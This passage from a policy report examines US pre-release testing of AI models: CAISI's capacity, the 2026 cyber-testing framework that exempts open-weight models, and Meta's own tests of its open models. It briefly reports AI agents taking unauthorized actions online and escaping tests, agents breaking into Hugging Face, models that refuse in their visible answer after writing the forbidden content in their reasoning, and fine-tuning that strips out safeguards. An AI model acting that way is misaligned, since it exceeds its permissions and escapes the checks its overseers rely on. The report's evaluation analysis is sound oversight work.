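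Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI. If the account is right, the arrangement could help CAISI get attention and money, but it could also make developers more nervous about sending models, especially those on bad terms with the president.

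The turnover matters for open models because a developer without an agreement needs someone at CAISI with the authority to negotiate one. The five companies already have agreements and know whom to contact. An acting director who also runs all of NIST has limited time for a start-up with one model.

### Help from other agencies and companies

CAISI can also draw on experts from elsewhere in government. In November 2024, its predecessor set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring together the government's experts on AI and national security. The first members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The National Security Agency, which collects foreign communications and protects government networks, took part through the Defense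 Department.

Under the May agreements, these experts can join tests and regularly give feedback. The national laboratories are especially valuable because they employ people who work on nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and CAISI could not hire an equivalent team on its budget. The intelligence agencies know more than CAISI about what foreign attackers are trying to do and where they get stuck. That knowledge would help testers choose tasks where a model's help would make a real difference.

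CAISI's list of duties is narrower than the agreements because it includes leading only unclassified evaluations. Another agency may therefore lead the classified ones, with CAISI connecting it to the developer and passing on the model. NIST has not published who leads the classified evaluations or how many models have undergone them. The executive order of June 2 gave the NSA a separate role.

It is also unclear how much computing power CAISI has. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, so it can handle a large open-weight model. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, which has some of the world's fastest supercomputers, or to another department. It is not public whether CAISI can already use those supercomputers for its tests.

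Private partners also provide some capacity. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, the first result of a partnership with CAISI, which chose the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem has 600 questions about work that could be used for good or harm, such as making a particular molecule. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which averaged about 50 percent accuracy, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models often answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

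DualChem fills part of the gap in chemistry left by CAISI's reports on Chinese models. Scale is keeping the data private so developers can't train models on it. Scale's research lead presented the benchmark as a way to study how much a model helps a novice, but it measures this only indirectly, since no novices take part.

The benchmark also took a long time to build, appearing 20 months after Scale and CAISI's predecessor announced their partnership in February 2025. Building a test takes much longer than running it on another model, which affects how many developers CAISI could serve.

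The British institute, UK AISI, has a larger budget than CAISI, and its results reflect this. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Both companies have agreements with CAISI, which may have reported problems in private, particularly if they were classified.

### Could CAISI handle many small developers?

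There is no official count of American open-weight releases, but at least nine American developers published notable open-weight models in 2025: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI, IBM, Ai2 and Arcee. Several published more than one. Reflection joined them in 2026.

If each of the nine sent CAISI one model a year and each assessment took about three weeks, as GLM-5.2's did, one team doing them in a row would need about 27 weeks, more than half the year. CAISI also has Chinese models and closed American models to test. Its other projects, according to NIST's list of recent news, include helping the General Services Administration evaluate AI that federal agencies might buy and writing guidance on statistics and on monitoring AI after release.

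Those 27 weeks would not include any malicious fine-tuning. Matching the $1 million budget of OpenAI's hypothetical attacker for each of nine models would cost $9 million, nearly CAISI's whole annual appropriation. CAISI cannot currently afford a serious worst-case test of every release, but a cheaper attempt would still be worth making.

CAISI also doesn't need to run its most expensive tests on every model. It could run its existing cyber and chemistry tests on each model it receives, which should take days, and reserve the expensive work for models that come close to a fixed danger level or beat every open model already available. If two or three models a year met either condition, the extra computing would cost $2–3 million, which would strain a $15 million budget but be fairly manageable on $28 million.

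Small developers also create more administrative work per model. Google can send CAISI ten models under one agreement, while ten start-ups with one model each would need ten agreements. Each start-up would have to consult lawyers and teach its employees the process, and would have fewer people than Google free to answer testers' questions in the weeks before a launch. CAISI could save much of this effort with a short standard agreement and a secure place to upload weights, but it has not publicly offered either.

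Timing could be a bigger problem than the yearly total. Two evaluations a month is a manageable average, but companies don't spread their launches evenly, and a competitor's announcement can prompt several to launch early at the same time. A large company can earn money from a hosted version of its model while it waits to publish the weights. A start-up that has promised investors an open model this month may skip a voluntary test, particularly if CAISI can't say when the results will be ready.

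## June to December 2026: the federal cyber-testing framework and its exemption for open models

In the summer of 2026 the White House created a second way to test AI models before release, separate from CAISI's agreements. President Trump ordered the program on June 2, and on August 4 officials briefed AI companies on its framework. People who knew about the briefing told reporters that open-weight models were exempt. The order is public but the framework isn't, so most of what is known about the exemption comes from anonymous sources.

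### The June order

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three agencies 60 days to set up the program: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" to get the model early and use it to protect critical infrastructure.

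NIST, CAISI's parent, has a small part in this:

| Task | Who is responsible | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the classified benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Determine what counts as a covered model | Director of the NSA | None listed |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Choose trusted partners | Developers and the government | None listed |

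The order does not mention CAISI. Trump listed the officials whom the NSA's director should consult about covered models, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but nobody from NIST or the Commerce Department. (The wording leaves it unclear whether the NSA's director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or both.)

Giving the NSA this job has some technical merit. Developers can't train a model on a secret benchmark, whereas models may score well on the public hacking tests in CAISI's reports by memorizing the answers. The NSA also knows more than CAISI about what foreign hackers can already do. But outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible.

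The program covers only hacking. A model that could help a beginner troubleshoot a failed pathogen experiment but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. So neither the order nor its exemption for open-weight models changes biological and chemical testing.

Trump ended Section 3 of the order by writing that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, as writing that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, but the clause is narrower than that. Congress could still create such a system, and officials keep whatever powers other laws give them, such as the export controls they had used against Anthropic.

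The signed order was milder than an earlier draft. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the draft had called for 90 days of access before publication. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the delay and softer language further support the view that technology executives have great influence over the White House.

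### A window that ends with trusted partners

Trump's order covers any model whose hacking ability is above a threshold, including open-weight models. But its procedure seems designed for closed models.

The 30-day period ends on the date when the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, rather than to the public. With a closed model, for example, the government might test it in March, banks and power companies might use it in April to find and repair their own flaws, and customers might get it in May. When a developer publishes a model's weights, banks and attackers get them on the same day.

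An open-weight developer could create a partner stage by running the model on its own servers for a few weeks, letting selected defenders use it there, and then publishing the weights. This would give defenders a head start, which matters because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are published. Sending partners the weights themselves would be riskier, since a single leak would amount to an early release.

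In July, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who advises the president on cybersecurity, told reporters that the order "also includes open-source scanning and deconfliction," according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open source AI models*. He was probably talking about ordinary open-source software rather than open AI models. The order uses those words to describe a clearinghouse that the Treasury had to set up by July 2 to coordinate the search for software flaws. Semafor also reported that an unnamed senior official had not ruled out further action on open-source AI because of concerns about China.

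### What officials told companies on August 4

The 60-day period ended on Saturday, August 1. On Monday, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials went over the framework with companies on Tuesday.

The White House invited staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to a Reuters report cited in UDN's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用*, a Taiwanese article that combines several agencies' reports. Unnamed sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) said that Nvidia's staff took part and that the group discussed open-source models. So at least one major American developer of open-weight models heard about the framework directly.

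The main accounts agree that open-weight models were left out, but they describe the exemption differently:

- **The Wall Street Journal** reported that it applied to open models made by American companies. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, cited people familiar with the matter.
- **Bloomberg** reported that Chinese open-weight models would escape testing. Its story appeared in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, and NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* carried an earlier version in which the White House had no immediate comment.
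- **Politico** presented it as an exemption for cheaper and less advanced software. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, relied on three people who described private conversations.

These versions are compatible if the framework excludes all open models, wherever they come from. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) supports that reading. Its sources said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. That would make the framework narrower than the order, which doesn't require a covered model to be closed-source.

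The outlets may have relied on the same few people who attended one meeting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Better support came eight days later, when WIRED reported that the White House planned to add open models to the framework once they reached the frontier. This plan would be unnecessary if open models were already included. WIRED cited a White House representative and people familiar with the discussions, according to *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), a Russian summary of the story.

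Officials had apparently described the exemption as temporary from the start. In *SCOOP*, published in The Daily Signal on August 5, Mitchell (2026) reported that officials had told the companies they were considering expanding the framework. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) likewise reported that open models were excluded "at least for now." The White House does not appear to have announced an expansion by December.

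### What an exemption from a voluntary test means

The exemption for open models is odd because the testing is voluntary for everyone. Ramkumar wrote that makers of the best closed models "would have to voluntarily submit" them, a contradiction that seems to describe the situation well. Industry executives told him it would be risky to skip the review, particularly if someone later found a safety problem. OpenAI had delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79*, a newsletter from a nonprofit research group, warned that the government might treat the framework as mandatory, since it had already tried to restrict access to frontier models in other ways.

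The main practical effect of the exemption is that open-weight developers don't face this pressure. They also have no clear way to volunteer a model for testing. Nolan reported in Fortune (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026) that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did.

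The exemption makes little difference to Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. A voluntary program depends on companies wanting good relations with the American government, and CAISI can download the Chinese models anyway. The exemption matters more for American developers of open models, who might have volunteered for testing under a more inclusive framework.

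The program's reach may be small even among closed models. Ramkumar's sources thought it was likely to involve OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. Those first three companies already had agreements with CAISI, so on this account the framework could give the government deeper cyber tests of their models but would not bring in any new developers.

According to Axios' sources, the framework also includes a clause that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models once developers have released them. This protects people who have built products on a model from the government using the framework to ban it. But it makes the period before release, which the exemption leaves uncovered, even more important.

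### A framework the public can't read

The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and Trump's order did not require it to. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News looked into it on September 10, and it does not appear to have come out since. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that a final agency decision of this kind is a public record.

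Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal AI rules, objected that the framework was the rulebook for protecting the public, writing on X that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." People who want less regulation were also unhappy. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

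Mitchell reported two defenses of the secrecy: national security and the fact that the document was still changing. National security is a good reason to hide the test questions. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train on it, and foreign hackers might learn which abilities worry the agency most. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that the government could classify the benchmark and still explain how the program works. I think he is right, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from a list of deadlines, eligible models and responsible offices.

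The second defense is weaker because agencies routinely publish drafts. NIST had published two drafts of its guidance on misuse and changed the second in response to comments.

Secrecy is especially awkward for developers of open models. A small company that wasn't at the meeting has to learn from the press whether its models are exempt, and it can't tell how close they are to a threshold that might apply next year.

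### Where CAISI fits

Accounts of who runs the reviews don't fully agree. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) describes national-security agencies creating the classified tests. Hammond listed NIST, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the White House science office among the agencies implementing the framework. Axios' sources said various administration officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

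The order, which is the best evidence available, gives NIST a right to be consulted about the benchmark and the framework but does not assign it any testing. CAISI may still do some of the work, because it has tested more models than most government offices and the three lead agencies can bring in others "as appropriate." But no published document assigns CAISI a task, and the public record does not show who would test a developer's model under the framework.

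The exemption almost certainly does not affect CAISI's own agreements. Trump wrote that the order does not impair agencies' existing legal authority, and CAISI's power to sign research agreements comes from an Act of Congress. The reported definition of a covered model also applies only within the framework. The five companies with agreements can therefore still submit open-weight models for any of CAISI's tests, and other developers can ask for an agreement.

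The existence of two programs could still hurt CAISI, because a developer with a small staff may reasonably conclude from the headlines that the government doesn't want to test open models. CAISI could correct that impression with a sentence on its website inviting developers to submit them, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

CAISI was also poorly placed to compete for attention. The Associated Press reported in its November story on the center that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* called the system that took shape between June and August an ad hoc review regime (Coleman, 2026). That seems fair, since one office has the testing agreements and another has the classified benchmark.

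### Speed and adoption

Cairncross gave the fullest public defense of the administration's approach on the day of the briefing, in a discussion with Misha Laskin, the head of Reflection AI, at the Black Hat cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas. He said a regulatory regime would strangle the industry and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. He wanted a flexible structure in which companies and officials exchange information and respond quickly.

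This is a reasonable objection to detailed rules, since a law that named particular benchmarks in 2025 would be of little use now. But it doesn't justify leaving open models out of a voluntary program in which officials can change the benchmark at any time. The flexible exchange of information that Cairncross described also sounds a lot like a pre-release test.

He also said the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the "preferential adoption by planet Earth." Nextgov/FCW noted that the White House had just excluded from its testing program the technology it hoped to spread around the world. A dangerous capability is a bigger problem in a widely used model.

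The administration does have a serious commercial worry. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, describes a November report from two groups in the House of Representatives, the Homeland Security Committee's Republicans and the select committee on China. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August, 60 percent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, and most of those were Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. (OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, and the figure leaves out companies that run models on their own machines.)

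American companies are also building on these models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model. One of the House report's main recommendations was that the United States support its own open-weight developers. If that succeeded, there would be more American models to test and more people relying on the results.

Testing might help American models compete. Some developers told Nolan that the exemption could hurt them, because customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. A hospital choosing between two similar models could well pick the one the NSA had examined. That would be unfortunate if the test covered only hacking, because the hospital would learn very little from it about whether the model gives good medical advice.

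In their July letter, more than 70 companies defended open models by arguing that security workers need them. An open letter on the website of Microsoft (2026) argues on economic grounds that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and let organizations save the most expensive models for the hardest problems. These are good reasons to publish weights, but not to publish them before a test instead of after it, since a start-up that gets a free model in June instead of May loses only a month.

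### Would a test slow releases down?

A month can matter to the developer, though. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27, and Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3, a stronger Chinese model, on August 25. If an American company had finished a rival to K3 in late July and then waited 30 days for the government, it would have launched its model just as GLM-5.3 arrived.

The order allows at most thirty days, and much of that time need not delay a launch, because testers can work while the company writes documentation, arranges hosting and prepares its own safety report. Moonshot and Z.ai both sold access to their models for more than a week before they planned to publish the weights. An American developer could do the same and earn money during the test, although under the framework, testers would get the model before any partners did.

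According to Axios' sources, submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access during the review. Open-weight models need these precautions much less, and the precautions could stop the company's engineers from fixing problems during that time.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible. Testing the final version gives the most accurate result but leaves the least time to act on it. An open-weight developer may need that time to retrain the model, so it would be better off with a quick test of an early version and a second test shortly before publication.

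The framework as reported would probably slow open releases if officials applied it to them unchanged, which is a good argument for writing different terms. CAISI needed only about three weeks to test GLM-5.2, so the test could be shorter than 30 days. A developer could also set a firm end date before testing begins and publish on that day unless the results gave it a reason to wait. The test would then be a very small burden in the usual case, where the results show nothing alarming.

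### Are open models too weak to matter?

Another possible defense of the exemption is that open models are less capable. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the best American models, and the AI experts CNN cited put them only months behind. The summer's alarming incidents had also involved closed models. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and on August 4 UK AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs. It would be sensible for an NSA team with limited time to start with those companies.

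But this argument doesn't justify exempting all open models. The order already excludes models below a capability threshold, so the exemption matters only for open-weight models that are good enough at hacking to cross it. Those are the models the government should most want to see before release.

If anything, the threshold should be lower for open models, because their developers can do so little when something goes wrong.

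Open models were also catching up quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that set off much of this debate, in April 2026. UK AISI had estimated that the latest open models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, which would put an open model at Mythos Preview's level between August and November. GLM-5.3 came out three weeks after the briefing, and in Anthropic's tests it built nearly as many complete browser exploits as Mythos Preview. UK AISI's estimate comes from Chinese models, so it is a poor guide to when an American open model will reach the same level, but it does show that an exemption based on open models' weakness could become outdated within months.

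The plan that WIRED reported would deal with much of this problem by including open models once they reach the frontier. How well it works depends on how officials define "frontier". According to the Russian summary, they had in mind the level of models such as Mythos and GPT-5.6. Open models will come under the program as they improve if that level stays fixed, but if officials raise it with every new closed model, an open model that is always five months behind will always be exempt, however dangerous it becomes.

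Someone also has to find out before release whether a model has reached the level. General benchmarks aren't enough to determine this, since Kimi K3 did much better on them than on hacking tests. The order's first step, in which a developer asks the government whether a model is covered, would work well for this if open-weight developers were allowed to take it.

### Mandatory tests for everyone

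Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted the government to require safety reviews of both open and proprietary models. A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times called the exemption a setback for him. Anthropic publishes no weights and competes with companies that do, so a burden on open models would help it commercially. But the rule would also bind Anthropic, and the company's commercial interest does not make the proposal a bad one.

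Under a voluntary test, the developer with the most to hide can opt out. A mandatory test would fix this, but it would also need a definition of which models it covers. If it covered only models near a fixed danger level, most open releases would not have to be tested.

The hardest objection to answer is that an American rule would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai, so an attacker could download one of their models while an American model waited for approval. The safety gained by waiting depends on how much risk the American model would add beyond that of models already available, and the government would need a test to measure that.

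Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed a compromise, an independent regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms help regulate their own industry. AI companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. Such a body could pay better salaries than CAISI and write rules faster than Congress. But if the largest closed developers dominated it, open-weight start-ups would have good reason to fear rules written by their competitors.

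### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on controlling advanced AI. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX. Meta and Nvidia have both published important open-weight models, and neither has a known agreement with CAISI.

The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on December 3 and agreed on a timetable, according to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of December, each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By January 31, 2027, they would have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

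An outside auditor could be useful for open models. If Nvidia's auditor insisted on seeing a malicious fine-tuning test before the company published a new Nemotron model, the accord would do something the August framework did not. The announced commitments don't require this. The controls are meant to ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," a response to the agents that escaped from tests that summer.

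These controls work while the model is inside the company. The main danger from an open-weight model begins after its release, when someone can deliberately use it to break into computer systems. A company with excellent internal controls could still publish a model that is very good at hacking hospitals. The auditor also works under a private contract, so the government might never see the results.

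Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. The White House told the Associated Press in November that Trump had formally established the force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies that have much of the expertise testers need, so he would be well placed to bring open models into the classified tests, but he has not publicly announced a plan to do so.

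### Congress

Two bills would have given some of this work a firmer legal basis. Representative Obernolte's bill to make CAISI permanent would protect the center from a president who wanted to close it, but permanence alone would not require any developer to send it a model.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of its sponsors, told Fortune that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned." A civilian agency could publish its procedures and take applications from companies that were not invited to the White House in August. It would still need help from the NSA on hacking and from the national laboratories on weapons, so some results would remain secret.

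Neither bill appears to have become law by early December, and no public order had brought open-weight models into the federal testing program. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its session ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

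## August 2025 to December 2026: which American open models the government saw before release

American developers released at least ten notable open-weight models between August 2025 and October 2026. Neither CAISI nor any of the developers is known to have said that a government office tested any of them before release. Nobody seems to have denied such testing either, so undisclosed tests remain possible.

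### What counts as evidence

The best evidence of a private test is a statement from a participant, in practice the developer or CAISI. A test may have happened even if neither has mentioned it. CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026 and has published nothing about most of them. The results of a classified test could stay secret for years.

Tests by the developer or by private evaluators such as METR and SecureBio don't count as government tests. Private evaluators may be as skilled as CAISI, but they can't normally compare a model's advice with classified information about weapons, and they have no duty to warn the agencies that protect power grids and hospitals.

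Not all government contact with a model counts as a test. Using a model for research at a federal laboratory doesn't test whether it could help someone build a weapon. CAISI may have tested a closed model that the developer later used to make an open one. That test would give officials some idea of what the open model can do, but the developer may have retrained it since, and a test through a hosted service doesn't show what attackers could do with the weights.

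Silence is still weak evidence against a test, because a developer usually gains from announcing that the government has examined its model. Suppose that 20 percent of open releases got a government test, and that developers would mention it three times out of four. (Both figures are invented for illustration.) The chance that a release had a test, if its developer says nothing about one, is then:

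(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) ≈ 6%

A secret test of any one release is unlikely, but if the cases are independent, the chance that the government secretly tested at least one of ten such releases is about 45 percent. The claim that it probably did not test a particular model is therefore much safer than the claim that it tested none of them.

### Ten releases

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 after running its own tests on a maliciously fine-tuned version. In October it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for sorting harmful content from harmless. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers how well the models classify content and how they respond to jailbreaks.

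Google introduced Gemma 4 in April 2026, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. Data Phoenix's *Arcee AI releases Trinity-Large-Thinking, a very capable open-weights reasoning model* reported that the start-up Arcee released Trinity-Large-Thinking and called it the strongest open model ever released outside China.

Meta published at least three open models in this period. Code World Model, a fairly small model for programming, came out in September 2025. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) dates the second to August 10, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the third on October 15.

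Reflection AI released the weights of its first open model, Beam, the next day. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) drew on the company's launch post, and the forecasting site FutureSearch gives the same date. Marshall also mentions two other American models that Reflection had compared with Beam earlier that month, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

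| Developer | Model | Weights public | CAISI agreement at the time | Government test before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | August 5, 2025 | Yes | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| Meta | Code World Model | September 2025 | None known | Not disclosed | Meta's preparedness report |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard | October 29, 2025 | Yes | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| Google | Gemma 4 | April 2026 | Announced in May 2026 | Not disclosed | R&D World |
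| Arcee | Trinity-Large-Thinking | 2026 | None known | Not disclosed | Data Phoenix |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer | August 10, 2026 | None known | Not disclosed | NVIDIA |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | By October 2026 | None known | Not disclosed | Marshall |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling | By October 2026 | None known | Not disclosed | Marshall |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | October 15, 2026 | None known | Not disclosed | Meta |
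| Reflection AI | Beam | October 16, 2026 | None known | Not disclosed | Marshall |

Only the two OpenAI releases came from a company that had already announced an agreement with CAISI. Google DeepMind's agreement became public the month after Gemma 4 came out. So most of the companies that had agreed to show CAISI their models were not publishing the leading American open-weight models.

Some entries are better supported than others. OpenAI and Meta published detailed accounts of how they tested gpt-oss and Code World Model, which would have been an obvious place to mention a government tester. For Gemma 4, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inkling and Trinity-Large-Thinking, the sources show little more than that the models came out, and a mention of CAISI in any of their model cards would change that model's entry.

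Microsoft, xAI, IBM and the nonprofit Ai2 also publish open-weight models, but no government test of those models has come to light. Some of these developers release many small models, each with its own model card, so a mention of testing could easily have been missed. An undisclosed test is more plausible for Microsoft and xAI, which have had agreements with CAISI since May 2026. UK AISI has reported weaknesses in closed American models, but it is not known to have tested an American open-weight model before release.

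### How Meta tested Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how a developer tests an open model on its own. The model has 32 billion parameters and specializes in writing code and reasoning about it. The report is dated May 2026, months after Meta released the weights.

Under its Frontier AI Framework, Meta had to judge whether the model could contribute to certain catastrophes. In cybersecurity, these included breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help, and exploiting serious unknown flaws in popular software before defenders could fix them. In biology and chemistry, Meta worried that a model might help people of low or moderate skill obtain medium-impact weapons, or help highly skilled people obtain high-impact biological weapons.

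Meta compared Code World Model with three open-weight models that were already public: gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. It reasoned that if the new model did no better than these, releasing it would add little risk.

The cyber tests included a multiple-choice quiz on hazardous knowledge, the 40 public challenges of Cybench, and ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for security workers. Meta also wrote 12 private challenges that required building a working exploit. Except in the quiz, each model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at every task, and one success counted as solving it.

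| Model | Quiz (% correct) | Cybench (solved, of 40) | Hack The Box (average % of steps) | Exploits (solved, of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 63.6 | 10 | 41.0 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4 | 11 | 41.9 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0 | 10 | 53.7 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5 | 7 | 54.2 | 1 |

Code World Model did not stand out on any of these tests, and Meta rated its cyber risk as "moderate." None of the four models fully broke into any of the Hack The Box machines, even though Meta told them which kinds of flaws to expect and gave them the answer to any step they failed. Llama 4 Maverick did best on the quiz and worst on Cybench, which suggests that quiz scores are a poor guide to hacking ability.

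Meta acknowledged that its tests did not include a realistic corporate network with defenders, although one of its own thresholds concerned such a network. I don't think this gap changes the result, because a model that can't take over one practice machine even with hints is very unlikely to take over a whole company's network. The gap would matter more for a stronger model. The simulated company network that UK AISI and CAISI used for Kimi K3 would test that threshold better, although it has no defenders either.

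A bigger concern is that Meta's scores look too low. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss solved 27.5 percent of the Cybench challenges, even with ten attempts at each, while CAISI measured 49.5 percent. The two may have used somewhat different versions of the tasks, but the gap is still large.

Part of the explanation may be Meta's simple agent program, which gave the models only a command line and Python. Meta also noticed that gpt-oss sometimes described how to solve a challenge without trying to solve it, and called this a possible "soft refusal." A tester who removed the refusals or built a better agent would probably have got better results from the model.

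Meta's comparison still holds if it underestimated all four models by about the same amount, but it may have underestimated some more than others. For example, soft refusals by gpt-oss would have lowered the baseline and made Code World Model look more dangerous by comparison, while soft refusals by Code World Model would have made it look less dangerous. A second tester with its own tools could have caught this kind of error, and CAISI was already running Cybench on other models.

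Meta also did not test what malicious fine-tuning could do to the model, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is too optimistic, because someone with no expertise can download a copy from which somebody else has already removed the refusals. OpenAI had published a fine-tuning study of gpt-oss the month before Meta released the weights. Meta cited the study and said it intended to try the approach on later open models.

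Meta used a broad set of biology tests, including private questions on viruses, human pathogens and laboratory procedures. Code World Model consistently scored no higher than the other three models. The results are weaker evidence about chemical weapons because Meta concentrated on biological agents. A government tester could have added the most in biology and chemistry, since Meta used proxy tests for weapons work and CAISI can consult people who know about actual weapons.

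Meta included gpt-oss in its baseline only a month after OpenAI published it, which was an early example of the shifting baseline that Wallace and colleagues had warned about. This made little difference here, because Code World Model was no stronger than gpt-oss.

### Meta's later models

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters. Its model card, reposted as *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers chemical and biological risks, hacking and loss of control. It rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower.

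Muse Spark Open is far larger, with 816 billion parameters. Meta wrote that it gave the model extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights. It reported "strong safeguards" and said the model had met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework. Meta had a model card ready at launch and said the full evaluation report would follow.

Attackers can remove those safeguards, so the more important result is how the model performs without them. Meta tested the original, closed Muse Spark before and after applying protections. When it announced the open version, it did not say whether it had also retrained the model the way an attacker might.

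Refusals can mislead testers even when nobody has tampered with the model. Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models. It found that a model sometimes refused in its visible answer after writing the forbidden content in its reasoning. A test that grades only the answer would pass the model, but anyone running an open-weight model at home can also read its reasoning.

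Irregular, a private security firm, had also tested the closed Muse Spark's hacking ability. *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes multi-stage attack scenarios and shorter tasks in network attacks, exploit development and avoiding detection. This testing may well have helped Meta understand the model family, but the government did not conduct it and it did not cover the open version.

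Meta's launch also weakened NTIA's reassurance that takedown requests to a few cloud companies could slow the spread of a very large model. According to Meta, Muse Spark Open runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so someone who had already downloaded it could keep using it at home whatever the cloud companies did.

Meta could easily have given CAISI the model before release. Seven outside services offered Muse Spark Open on launch day, and the software had been adapted to chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. At least some of these companies almost certainly had the weights, or a version close to them, before the public did.

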